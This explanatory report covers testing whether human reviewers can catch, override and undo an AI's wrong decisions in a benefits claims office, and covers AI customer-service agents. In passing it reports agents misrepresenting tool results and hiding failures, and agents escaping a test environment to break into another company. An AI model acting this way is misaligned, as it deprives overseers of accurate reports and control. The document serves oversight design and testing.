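These tests require somebody to know the right answer. Rules determine whether a holiday payment counts as regular income, but it may take judgment to decide whether a claimant's circumstances amount to "exceptional hardship". The office can ask three experienced people to decide each proposed test case independently, and plant it only if all three agree.

An organisation can measure consistency even when it can't establish which decisions were right. Suppose two reviewers who decide hardship claims independently, without seeing the AI's recommendation, agree with each other 70% of the time, but reviewers who see the recommendation accept it 95% of the time. Even an AI that always gave the answer most reviewers would give would match a typical independent reviewer only about 82% of the time, so most of the gap between 82% and 95% probably comes from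 deference to the AI.

Fairness is harder still to test, because an output can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that anyone testing whether people detect unfairness must first choose a standard. The claims office might decide that nationality should make no difference, then plant pairs of files that differ only in nationality and recommendation. A reviewer who sees only one file of a pair cannot notice the difference, so the office would have to give both files to the same reviewer, some days apart, or ask someone to compare decisions across the team.

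## How can an organisation test whether staff can stop, change and undo what the AI decided?

A reviewer who notices that the AI has counted holiday pay as regular wages helps the claimant only if the office acts on the override. Suppose the claims reviewers override 30 of the day's 50 wrong recommendations, but one override in ten never reaches the payment system. The office then corrects only 27 errors, or 54%, though it reports a catch rate of 60%. Planted errors would not reveal the lost overrides, because the office stops planted cases before they reach the payment and letter systems.

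### Following an override to the bank account

To test the whole route, the office can invent a claimant whose bank account and postal address it controls. Starting in a test copy of the software is safer, but the copy may lack the live system's links to the bank and its overnight runs, where overrides could easily get lost. The office should therefore repeat the test with a few invented claims in the live system.

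The reviewer is given a wrong refusal and told to override it, so this test doesn't depend on her spotting the error. A colleague notes each screen she has to open, how long the override takes and whether a manager has to approve it. If a manager does, the colleague also checks what happens while he is on holiday. The claim might wait for him, or the refusal might go out automatically after two days.

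Once the override is in the system, the office checks everything that depends on it.

| What to check | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Payment | The money never arrives, or the amount still uses the AI's income figure |
| Letter | The claimant gets a refusal as well as a payment |
| Customer record | Telephone staff still see "refused" and tell her so |
| Other systems | A debt or fraud team keeps acting on the old result |
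| Next automatic run | The system recalculates the claim and refuses it again |

The last failure is easy to miss because the override works at first. Suppose the system recalculates every claim at the end of the month, and the reviewer changed only the result, from "refuse" to "pay". The system will read the same payslip, count the holiday payment as wages again and stop paying the claim. To prevent this, the office needs to record that the holiday payment was a one-off, as well as the corrected result.

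The system shouldn't just lock the result, because the claimant may later find a better-paid job. A good test therefore has a second step in which the office raises the invented claimant's wages. The system should use the new wages and still leave out the holiday payment.

A few test cases of each kind are enough to find a fault that occurs every time, but they can easily miss an occasional one. If 5% of overrides fail at random, the office would need 59 test cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It would do better to compare its list of real overrides with the payments and letters that followed. At 49 overrides a day, a computer can check all of them, and a person can look into those that don't match.

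### Is it more work to disagree than to agree?

An override can work and still take so much effort that reviewers avoid it. The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends which immigration cases staff should consider for which action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. According to the group's report, *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and they have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

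The Home Office describes the tool differently in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). It says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate. After accepting a recommendation, staff still have to enter the action in a separate casework system for it to happen. The Home Office also says it checks a random sample of data from the tool's rules every year.

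Both accounts could be true, since managers can encourage officials to reject recommendations while the software makes rejecting them more work. Privacy International campaigns against the government's immigration policies, but its claim about explanations comes from documents that the Home Office disclosed. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of the tool, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold some material, not whether officials review recommendations properly. Better evidence would be how often officials accept recommendations, and whether that changes when they have to explain acceptances too.

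In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses when reviewing whether a migrant on bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), reviewers can only accept or reject the second tool's recommendation, which is usually to keep the tag or to move the person to a device that isn't attached to the body. An automatically generated "harm score" determines how long the person stays on each device.

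If this is accurate, the score could still determine the timing even when a reviewer rejects the recommendation. The claims office should therefore include test cases where the right answer is something other than "pay" or "refuse", such as paying a smaller amount or asking for a missing payslip. It should also check whether reviewers can correct the income figure behind a recommendation.

An office can easily measure how much more effort it takes to override the AI than to accept its decision. It tells several reviewers the right answers to 20 invented cases, so that they spend no time thinking, and times them as they enter ten acceptances and ten overrides. If an acceptance takes five seconds and an override takes three minutes and five seconds, a reviewer with 4.2 minutes per case can spend just over four minutes reading a file she accepts, but only 67 seconds reading one she overrides,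 without falling behind.

The office can test whether having to write a reason makes reviewers more careful or only discourages overrides by requiring reasons on randomly chosen days and telling reviewers each morning whether the requirement applies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the override rate from 4.9% to 6%, it needs about 6,700 recommendations under each arrangement, or seven working days of each. It should run the trial for longer because some days bring harder claims. Someone should then recheck the overrides blind. If most of the additional overrides on days without the requirement are right, the requirement was making reviewers accept errors.

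### Testing authority in practice

The EDPS recommends that a reviewer's task description explicitly mention the power to override. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, with reporting lines that reflect this. An auditor can confirm both from documents, but the organisation also has to ask its staff whether they can override the AI in practice. In the Polish job centres, for example, some managers banned overrides that the rules allowed.

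Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command should do the interviews and ask about events instead of opinions. A reviewer who is asked whether she feels able to override the system is likely to say yes out of politeness. The interviewer will learn more by asking her to describe her last override, how her manager responded, and the last time she accepted a recommendation she thought was wrong. With only ten reviewers, a manager could easily work out who said what, so the interviewer should report common problems without quotations or case details. People who have recently left may speak more freely, although some will have grievances.

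The office can check what staff say against performance records, comparing the appraisals, bonuses and promotions of those who override the AI often with those of their colleagues. Some frequent overriders are bad at the job, so the fair comparison is between reviewers whose overrides usually prove right on a blind recheck and equally accurate colleagues who override less. Ten people are too few for statistics, so someone has to read the files. A note that a reviewer is "thorough but slow" deserves attention if she is slow because she corrects the AI. EU law will forbid platforms to punish overseers for overriding the AI, but a claims office has to find out for itself whether this is happening.

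Escalated cases show whether supervisors back reviewers who disagree with the AI. The office could take 20 cases in which a reviewer wanted to depart from a recommendation and asked a supervisor to decide. For each case, it would record how long the supervisor took to answer, whether they opened the payslips, and whether the AI's decision took effect in the meantime. Suppose supervisors sided with the AI in 18 of the 20, but a blind recheck finds that the reviewer was right in 12. In at least ten cases, then, a supervisor overruled a reviewer who was right, and those reviewers may be slower to escalate next time.

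The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. For example, after a reviewer overrides an invented refusal, a message might claim that the system has already verified the claimant's income. A confident reviewer would recheck the payslip and keep her decision. The exercise tests whether she holds to a correct judgment under pressure, which planted errors don't test. But it involves deceiving staff, and reviewers who expect false messages may start to ignore true ones. The office should use it rarely, explain it afterwards and keep the results out of appraisals.

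### A drill of the power to halt the system

When a fault affects hundreds of cases, overriding them one at a time is a poor response. The EDPS recommends giving operators "stop-the-line" authority, the power to pause or halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. An office can test this power with a drill, as it would a fire alarm.

Suppose a new version of the AI treats fortnightly wages as weekly. The person running the drill gives one reviewer several invented claims with this fault and starts a clock when she opens the first. The drill records how long she takes to suspect a common cause, whether she knows how to halt the system, and how long the system takes to stop. The office issues about 125 recommendations an hour, so if a halt takes three hours to arrange, about 375 go out first. If only a director can order the halt and he is away until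 the next day, the number could exceed 1,000.

Stopping the AI may not stop actions it has already started. Letters may be waiting at the printer, and payments may be in a file for the bank. The drill should check each of these queues, ideally at a quiet time and with only the invented claims at risk.

The organisation should also test how the office works without the AI, because an office that has never worked this out will hesitate to stop it. The ICO suggests having a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it can be used while developers fix the fault. At ten minutes a file, ten reviewers can decide 420 claims a day, and the other 580 would join a backlog. After two days 1,160 people would be waiting, and somebody would have to decide which of them most urgently needed money for rent.

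A false alarm is the harder test of whether staff can halt the system safely. If a reviewer stops it for half a day over a fault that doesn't exist, her managers will have a backlog and no fault to justify it. The office could run one drill in which the suspicious claims are correct and observe how managers treat the reviewer who raised the alarm. If they complain about the lost time, other reviewers will probably wait longer before they act.

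After halting the AI, the office has to find and repair the decisions the fault has already affected. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again and overturning them, for example after one rogue reviewer has made many bad ones. To test whether it can find decisions affected by a fault, the office can collect ten claims in which it knows the AI miscounted holiday pay, then ask its technical staff to list every claim with that fault. If the list contains only six of the ten, the search is missing cases. The office may find that it can't search at all, because it stored each claimant's total income but not the payments the AI counted towards it.

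### Complaining as a customer would

A claimant sees only a letter, a telephone number and perhaps an online form, not these internal controls. A member of staff who doesn't handle complaints can play an invented claimant who has been wrongly refused, and try to get the decision corrected using only what the letter says. The tester records how long it takes to find the right form, how many times they have to make contact, and when they first reach a person.

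The office learns more if it sends in several complaints that differ in how much help they give the second reviewer.

| Trial complaint | Right result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "You counted my holiday pay as wages" | The office pays | The second reviewer can't or won't correct a plain error |
| "I think this decision is wrong" | The office pays | The second reviewer checks the complaint but not the case |
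| "I think this decision is wrong", about a correct refusal | The office explains the refusal | The office pays anyone who complains |

The second complaint is probably the best test, because many claimants don't know which rule the office got wrong. A reviewer who reopens the evidence will still find the holiday payment, but one who reads only the first reviewer's notes will see "income above limit", agree, and send the same answer in different words.

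The office can check the logs to see which of these happened. For both real and trial complaints, it can count how often the second reviewer opened the payslips before replying, and how often that reviewer was a different person from the first. Testers should make trial complaints by telephone and post as well as online, and at least one should write in poor English. If only fluent complaints succeed, the office is failing to correct errors for people who are less able to argue their case.

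### AI agents that act before anyone looks

These tests matter more when the AI acts without waiting for a reviewer. The ICO defines an AI agent as a system built on a large language model, with tools, memory and some freedom in how it uses them to complete a task. In customer service, such an agent might read a customer's message, look up the account, and issue a refund, refuse one or close the account within seconds.

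From 8 October to 20 November 2026, the ICO ran a call for evidence on how data protection law applies to AI agents. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) lists 45 questions under six themes, including automated decision-making. Malcolm (2026), an executive director at the ICO, said in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* that guidance would follow in spring 2027.

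Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises some expectations the call already sets out. Organisations should choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, and set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. The ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. Organisations must also consider the whole chain of actions when they assess whether a decision was automated, because a person's input at one point isn't necessarily meaningful.

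Suppose the claims office's new agent misreads "I'm closing my old bank account" as a request to close the claim. It closes the claim, cancels the next payment and drafts a letter, which a member of staff approves because it is clear and polite. The member of staff became involved only after the agent had made the decision that mattered. The law firm TLT reports in *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) that the ICO is concerned that inaccurate information can spread through such a chain and affect later decisions.

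TLT says many organisations are already deploying AI agents. The ICO describes limits on access and tools, and human approval for high-risk actions, as emerging approaches. This is evidence of which controls organisations are trying in 2026, but it doesn't measure how many customers those controls protect from a wrong refusal or closure. For now, an office with an AI customer-service agent has to rely mainly on its own tests.

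### Thresholds, delays, reversals and handovers

An approval threshold makes the agent wait for a person's approval before taking certain actions. Suppose the agent handles 400 requests a day and a proper approval takes five minutes. One person has time for 84 approvals a day, so checking every request would take nearly five people. Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, which is another reason not to check everything.

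A threshold set in money, which many offices would naturally choose, protects the office better than the customer. If only refunds above £200 need approval, for example, a refusal never does, because it costs the office nothing. Suppose instead that the office requires approval for all 40 account closures, the 25 refusals that matter most to customers and the 15 largest refunds. Those 80 approvals take 400 minutes, or nearly one person's working day.

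Testers should try to get around the threshold. They can ask for refunds of £199, £200 and £201, then ask for £600 in four parts to see whether the office adds them up. They should also check where the threshold is enforced. If it exists only in the agent's instructions, an agent that misapplies them can still send the money. It is safer if the payment system rejects any refund above the threshold that lacks a person's approval, and a tester can confirm this by submitting one without approval.

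The halt drill should test whether staff can cut off the agent's access to payments and accounts, because a button that only sends the agent a request to stop is weaker. Recent incidents at AI companies support this precaution. The ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about their testing of agents. TLT mentions one case in which OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents weren't doing customer service, and an agent that issues refunds may never do anything similar.

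With delayed execution, the agent decides immediately but the action takes effect later, so staff or the customer can cancel it. A seven-day delay works well for account closures, since a customer who gets a message on the first day has a week to object. It works badly for refunds, because customers would have to wait for money they are owed. An organisation can test the delay by objecting on the sixth day, both by replying to the message and by telephone, and checking whether the account stays open. The delay gives no protection if the customer never reads the message and no staff member checks the pending closures. At 40 closures a day, staff would have 280 pending closures to check at any time.

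To test whether staff can undo a decision, the office copies an invented customer's record, lets the agent close the account, has a staff member reopen it and compares the reopened record with the copy. The reopened account may be missing its payment date, earlier messages or a note that the customer is deaf. The comparison should use the payment and account records instead of the agent's summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented what their tools had done or gave reports that concealed failures. The ICO says detailed logs are a way to reconstruct what an agent did.

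A handover can fail even when the customer reaches a person, because a member of staff who can only apologise and open a ticket doesn't meet the ICO's standard for meaningful involvement. Testers should ask for a person directly in some tests, and in others describe a serious problem without asking for one, such as having no money for food until the account reopens. They should note whether the AI agent stops acting on the account while the customer waits, whether the member of staff can see the conversation, and whether the handover still works at eleven at night.

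### What nobody can undo

Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's mistakes can be costly or irreversible. Staff can often reverse the entry in the office's records without undoing the mistake's effect on the customer.

| Agent's action | What staff can do later | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a payment | Pay it with arrears | Debt, or a lost home |
| Closes an account | Reopen it | Payments and deadlines missed in between |
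| Refunds the wrong person | Ask for the money back | A loss, if the person has spent it |
| Deletes a document | Restore a backup, if there is one | Evidence that the customer can't replace |
| Sends health details to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete them | The stranger has read them |

A person's approval matters most before the last two actions, because correcting them later may achieve little or nothing. But a wrong £20 refund costs less than the staff time needed to prevent it.

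When a refusal or closure is wrong, the harm to the customer depends largely on how quickly the office corrects it. The woman with the holiday payment loses almost nothing if the office corrects the rent claim the same afternoon, but if the correction takes six weeks, her landlord may already have begun to evict her by the time she gets all the money she was owed. A test of reversal should therefore record how many days the customer went without the money, as well as whether the office eventually paid it.

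## What should be done when the tests show that oversight is failing?

Suppose the claims office plants 80 wrong recommendations in a quarter and its reviewers correct only 32 (40%). The remedy depends on why the other 48 were not corrected. For example, if reviewers noticed the errors but the software lost their overrides, the office needs to fix the software, and training the reviewers would not solve the problem.

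| What the tests show | Remedy to try first | Rough cost in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide claims wrongly even without the AI | Training in the income rules, then regular practice | Half a day for ten reviewers, or about 210 full readings |
| They are right alone but switch to the AI's wrong answer | Recording their own decision first, and training on the AI's known failures | About half a minute a case, and no more skimming |
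| They are right in tests but miss errors in ordinary work | Fewer cases each, or selective review | Up to 14 more reviewers |
| They notice errors but don't override, or the override gets lost | Changing the targets, permissions or software | Mostly managers' and programmers' time |

### Fewer cases and more varied work

The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods after grave or distressing decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted diagnosis in pathology, provides some support for workload limits. Time pressure made people's estimates lean further towards the AI's. This suggests that more time would help, but it doesn't show how many more errors a reviewer would catch with 42 cases a day than with 100.

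Reading every file in full takes 24 reviewers instead of ten. If they caught every error, they would correct 50 wrong recommendations a day instead of 30, so each additional correction would take nearly five hours of extra paid work. That may be worthwhile when a family would otherwise lose its home, but it is a lot to spend on stopping a £10 overpayment.

Both the EDPS and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, and Mitchell and colleagues also suggest alternating between doing a task with and without the AI. Neither gives an effect size. Rotation should help most when reviewers are losing attention, but it won't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to check a decision, such as the rule on holiday pay.

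Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results in appraisals. With 80 planted errors a quarter, each claims reviewer sees only about eight, so a single miss could justify a break but not a note on her record.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

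Reviewers who trust the AI too much might do better if they had to record their own judgement before seeing its advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it, and they reportedly disagree only 3.2% of the time. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged whether three defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI that was always wrong. Across the two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before giving their own judgement. The first experiment included no correct advice, so it can't show whether deciding first also makes people reject good advice.

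*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. The 199 participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

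| | AI's answer shown immediately | One of the three forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Wrong advice cut accuracy from 49% to 8%, and the forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss. When the researchers counted the whole answer, including the replacement ingredient, the share following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

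Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants with a forcing design chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its answer immediately. That gap could also be chance, but a similar one would matter in the claims office, where the AI is right far more often. Catching another 19% of the 50 wrong recommendations would correct nine or ten more a day, while a five-point drop in accuracy on the 950 correct ones would add about 48 errors. An office that tries such a design therefore has to measure false overrides as well as the catch rate.

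Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse on cases the AI got wrong when they trusted the system more or liked it better. A manager who lets reviewers choose their favourite screen could easily get the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

Later tests have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who were asked reflective questions thought more critically about the AI's suggestions but still tended to follow wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't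 much enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing can also backfire. Participants in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's. This did not offset the harm from false AI text, and participants relied on the AI more once the requirement was removed, possibly because they had disliked the effort. The study recommends forcing only where the AI isn't highly confident. In the claims office, that would exempt the holiday payment from forcing if the AI were highly confident in its wrong answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that users often find the most effective designs the most frustrating, and that too much disruption can reduce performance.

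Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation is still worth trying for claims they read in full, because they already form their own view of those claims. It can't make a one-minute skim an adequate review. Even a 20-second reflective question on each of 100 daily cases would take 33 minutes, enough time to review about eight cases at the current pace.

### Training on failures and practice without the AI

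*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a remedy that is much easier to implement. Participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and then without it. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. But even with a warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone.

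The claims office could therefore tell reviewers that five recommendations in 100 are wrong, instead of calling the system 95% accurate. It would be better still to list the kinds of cases the system is known to get wrong, and to update that list whenever the system changes. However, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites research in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

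Regular practice without the AI addresses fading skill. If each reviewer decided two claims a week from the original documents, the team would spend 200 minutes a week on about 20 claims. The office could draw these claims at random from those where another reviewer had accepted the AI's recommendation. The practice would then double as blind review and produce about 1,000 checked decisions a year.

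Reviewers need feedback on which of their practice decisions were wrong. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they decided alone. Without feedback, a reviewer who has learned from the AI that holiday pay counts as regular income would practise that error.

### Two reviewers for grave decisions

For decisions with serious consequences, such as disciplinary proceedings or withdrawing funds, the EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person review the case independently. In the claims office, this might apply to stopping a payment that someone already lives on.

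The benefit depends heavily on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows what would happen if the office reviewed all 1,000 recommendations this way.

| Arrangement | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong final decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
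| One reviewer | 60% | 2% | 39 |
| Two reviewers, and either can override | 84% | 4% | 46 |
| Two reviewers, and a third settles disagreements | 65% | 0.1% | 19 |

Letting either reviewer override the AI catches the most errors but leaves more wrong decisions than a single reviewer does. It could still suit decisions where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, such as stopping someone's only income. In practice, extra reviewers would help less than the table shows, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things. Having two reviewers for the 20 most serious decisions each day would take an extra 200 minutes, about half of one person's working day.

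### Reading 420 cases and leaving 580

Selective review means sending uncertain or high-stakes cases to people and letting the AI's decisions on the rest take effect automatically. If the ten reviewers read only the 420 files they have time for in a day, nobody sees the errors among the other 580.

The number of errors left depends on how the office chooses the 420. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations are refusals and 20 are payments. Suppose also that the AI reports low confidence in 28 of the 50, most of which involve misread digits, and high confidence in the other 22, which include the holiday payment.

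| The 420 cases that people read | Wrong recommendations read | Wrong recommendations unread |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 21 | 29 |
| The cases with the lowest confidence | 28 | 22, including the holiday payment |
| All 300 refusals and the 120 least certain payments | 41 | 9, all of them payments |

The last option looks best for claimants. With it, errors also make up nearly 10% of the reviewers' queue instead of 5%, which should make them easier to notice. Reviewers may prefer it too, since participants in grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues found checking everything frustrating and felt better about concentrating on borderline cases.

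The AI should not be the only means of choosing which cases go to people, because it can hardly be relied on to pass on a serious case that it doesn't recognise as serious. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a British health service offered to patients. In 2018 a regulator raised concerns about cases in which the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

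Selective review can also miss the same kind of error every day without anyone finding out. The office should set aside perhaps 40 of its 420 daily readings for a random sample of the cases it would otherwise leave unread. Over 20 working days, that is 800 files. If 2% of them were wrong, the office would find about 16 errors, which could be enough to reveal a pattern and justify changing the selection rule. The decisions that remain unread are still solely automated, so they need the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

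### Should an office rely on reviewers at all?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such policies can do harm. He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require. The promise of a human check still reassures the public and officials, so governments adopt systems they would otherwise have to question. When a system fails, its managers and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

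Green gives the example of Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but they had not chosen to use a system with that record.

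Green would make agencies show that a system is suitable before they adopt it. An agency would have to publish experimental evidence that people can oversee the system and that it improves their decisions. The experiments could start with members of the public, but would have to include the staff who will use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would have to keep monitoring the system while it is in use.

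Green's main demand holds despite several objections, because the office chose the system and can run the tests, and a claimant can't do either. One objection is that human oversight has a better record than Green allows. The child welfare call workers, for instance, were less likely to follow scores that the tool had miscalculated. Short experiments before adoption also can't show how reviewers will perform in their second year, and claimants may wait longer for their money while the office gathers evidence. These are good reasons to test quickly and keep testing.

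Johann Laux starts from similar doubts but would keep human overseers and subject them to institutionalised distrust, with shared decisions, rotating roles and a right to challenge the outcome. He would also make organisations justify how they use and oversee AI, and have separate bodies check one another. These measures would give a claimant some protection no matter how her reviewer failed.

Such institutions cost money, and some of their parts conflict. Rotation removes reviewers just as they have learned the AI's faults. Groups can amplify their members' errors, and reviewers at each layer may assume that those at another have done the checking. The claims office should start with the parts that depend least on a reviewer's attention, such as audits by a team with a different manager and notices that show claimants the income figure the AI used.

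Full automation would remove the review step and use the reviewers' time to correct mistakes. Green would rely mainly or entirely on an algorithm where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. The claims office could use its reviewers' 4,200 minutes a day to audit 100 random decisions (1,000 minutes), call each of the 300 people it refuses for five minutes (1,500 minutes), and fully reconsider 170 claims (1,700 minutes). Such a call would probably have uncovered the holiday payment.

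But some people won't answer the telephone, and others won't contest a decision even when they should. In the American figures for nursing-facility care, patients and their providers appealed only 18% of denials. A successful appeal may also come too late to prevent an eviction. Once the reviewers are gone, a manager who needs to save money may cut the auditors next, so the office should commit publicly to a minimum level of auditing and appeals.

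The remaining option is to withdraw the tool. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, violate rights in ways that neither greater accuracy nor better oversight can fix. He would also leave a decision entirely to people when it requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

People also make mistakes without AI, and they take longer. If the claims office withdrew its system, its backlog would grow just as it does when the office halts the AI, and the claimants waiting might miss their rent too. Green points out that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean leaving everything else unchanged. For example, the office could simplify its income rules or use AI to find the relevant payslips without recommending a decision.

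### Repair, automate or withdraw?

To choose between these options, the office needs to compare how many wrong decisions the AI makes alone, reviewers make with the AI, and reviewers make without it. The tests that hide the AI's output can supply the last figure.

| What the tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Review prevents more harm than it causes but misses too much, or a fault that the office can fix explains why it fails | Repair the oversight and test again |
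| Review still does no good after repair, but the AI is more accurate than unaided staff, clear rules settle the cases, and the office can correct mistakes before they do lasting harm | Automate openly, with audits and appeals, if the law allows it |
| The AI is less accurate than unaided staff, or it makes grave errors that neither review nor appeals can prevent or undo in time | Withdraw the AI from these decisions |

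With a false override rate of 2%, the claims reviewers have to catch more than 38% of errors to leave fewer wrong decisions than the AI alone. Their true catch rate on errors like the planted ones is very probably above 38% if they catch 40 or more of 80, and very probably below it if they catch 20 or fewer. The 32 caught in the opening example is consistent with a rate above or below 38%, so the office should repair what it can and plant more errors before it gives up on review. Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, so a score just above 40 is not very reassuring.

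A simple count of errors can also give the wrong answer. Suppose reviewers prevent 20 wrongful refusals a day but wrongly approve 25 small payments. The office then makes five more wrong decisions than the AI would alone, yet few people would want it to stop the reviews. The office should decide how to weight each kind of error before it sees the results, or it may choose weights that justify what it already does.

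The office should set a deadline for repairs, perhaps two quarters, because otherwise it can keep a failing system indefinitely by promising more training. During repairs, a second person should read the file before the office issues any of its most serious refusals. The office can also choose differently for different types of claim. It might automate small, clear payments, repair its review of ordinary refusals, and withdraw the AI from hardship cases, where staff have to use their judgement.

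None of these choices helps people the office has already refused. If the tests show that reviewers usually miss misclassified holiday pay, the office should search its past refusals for the same mistake and pay the affected claimants what it owes them, without waiting for them to appeal.
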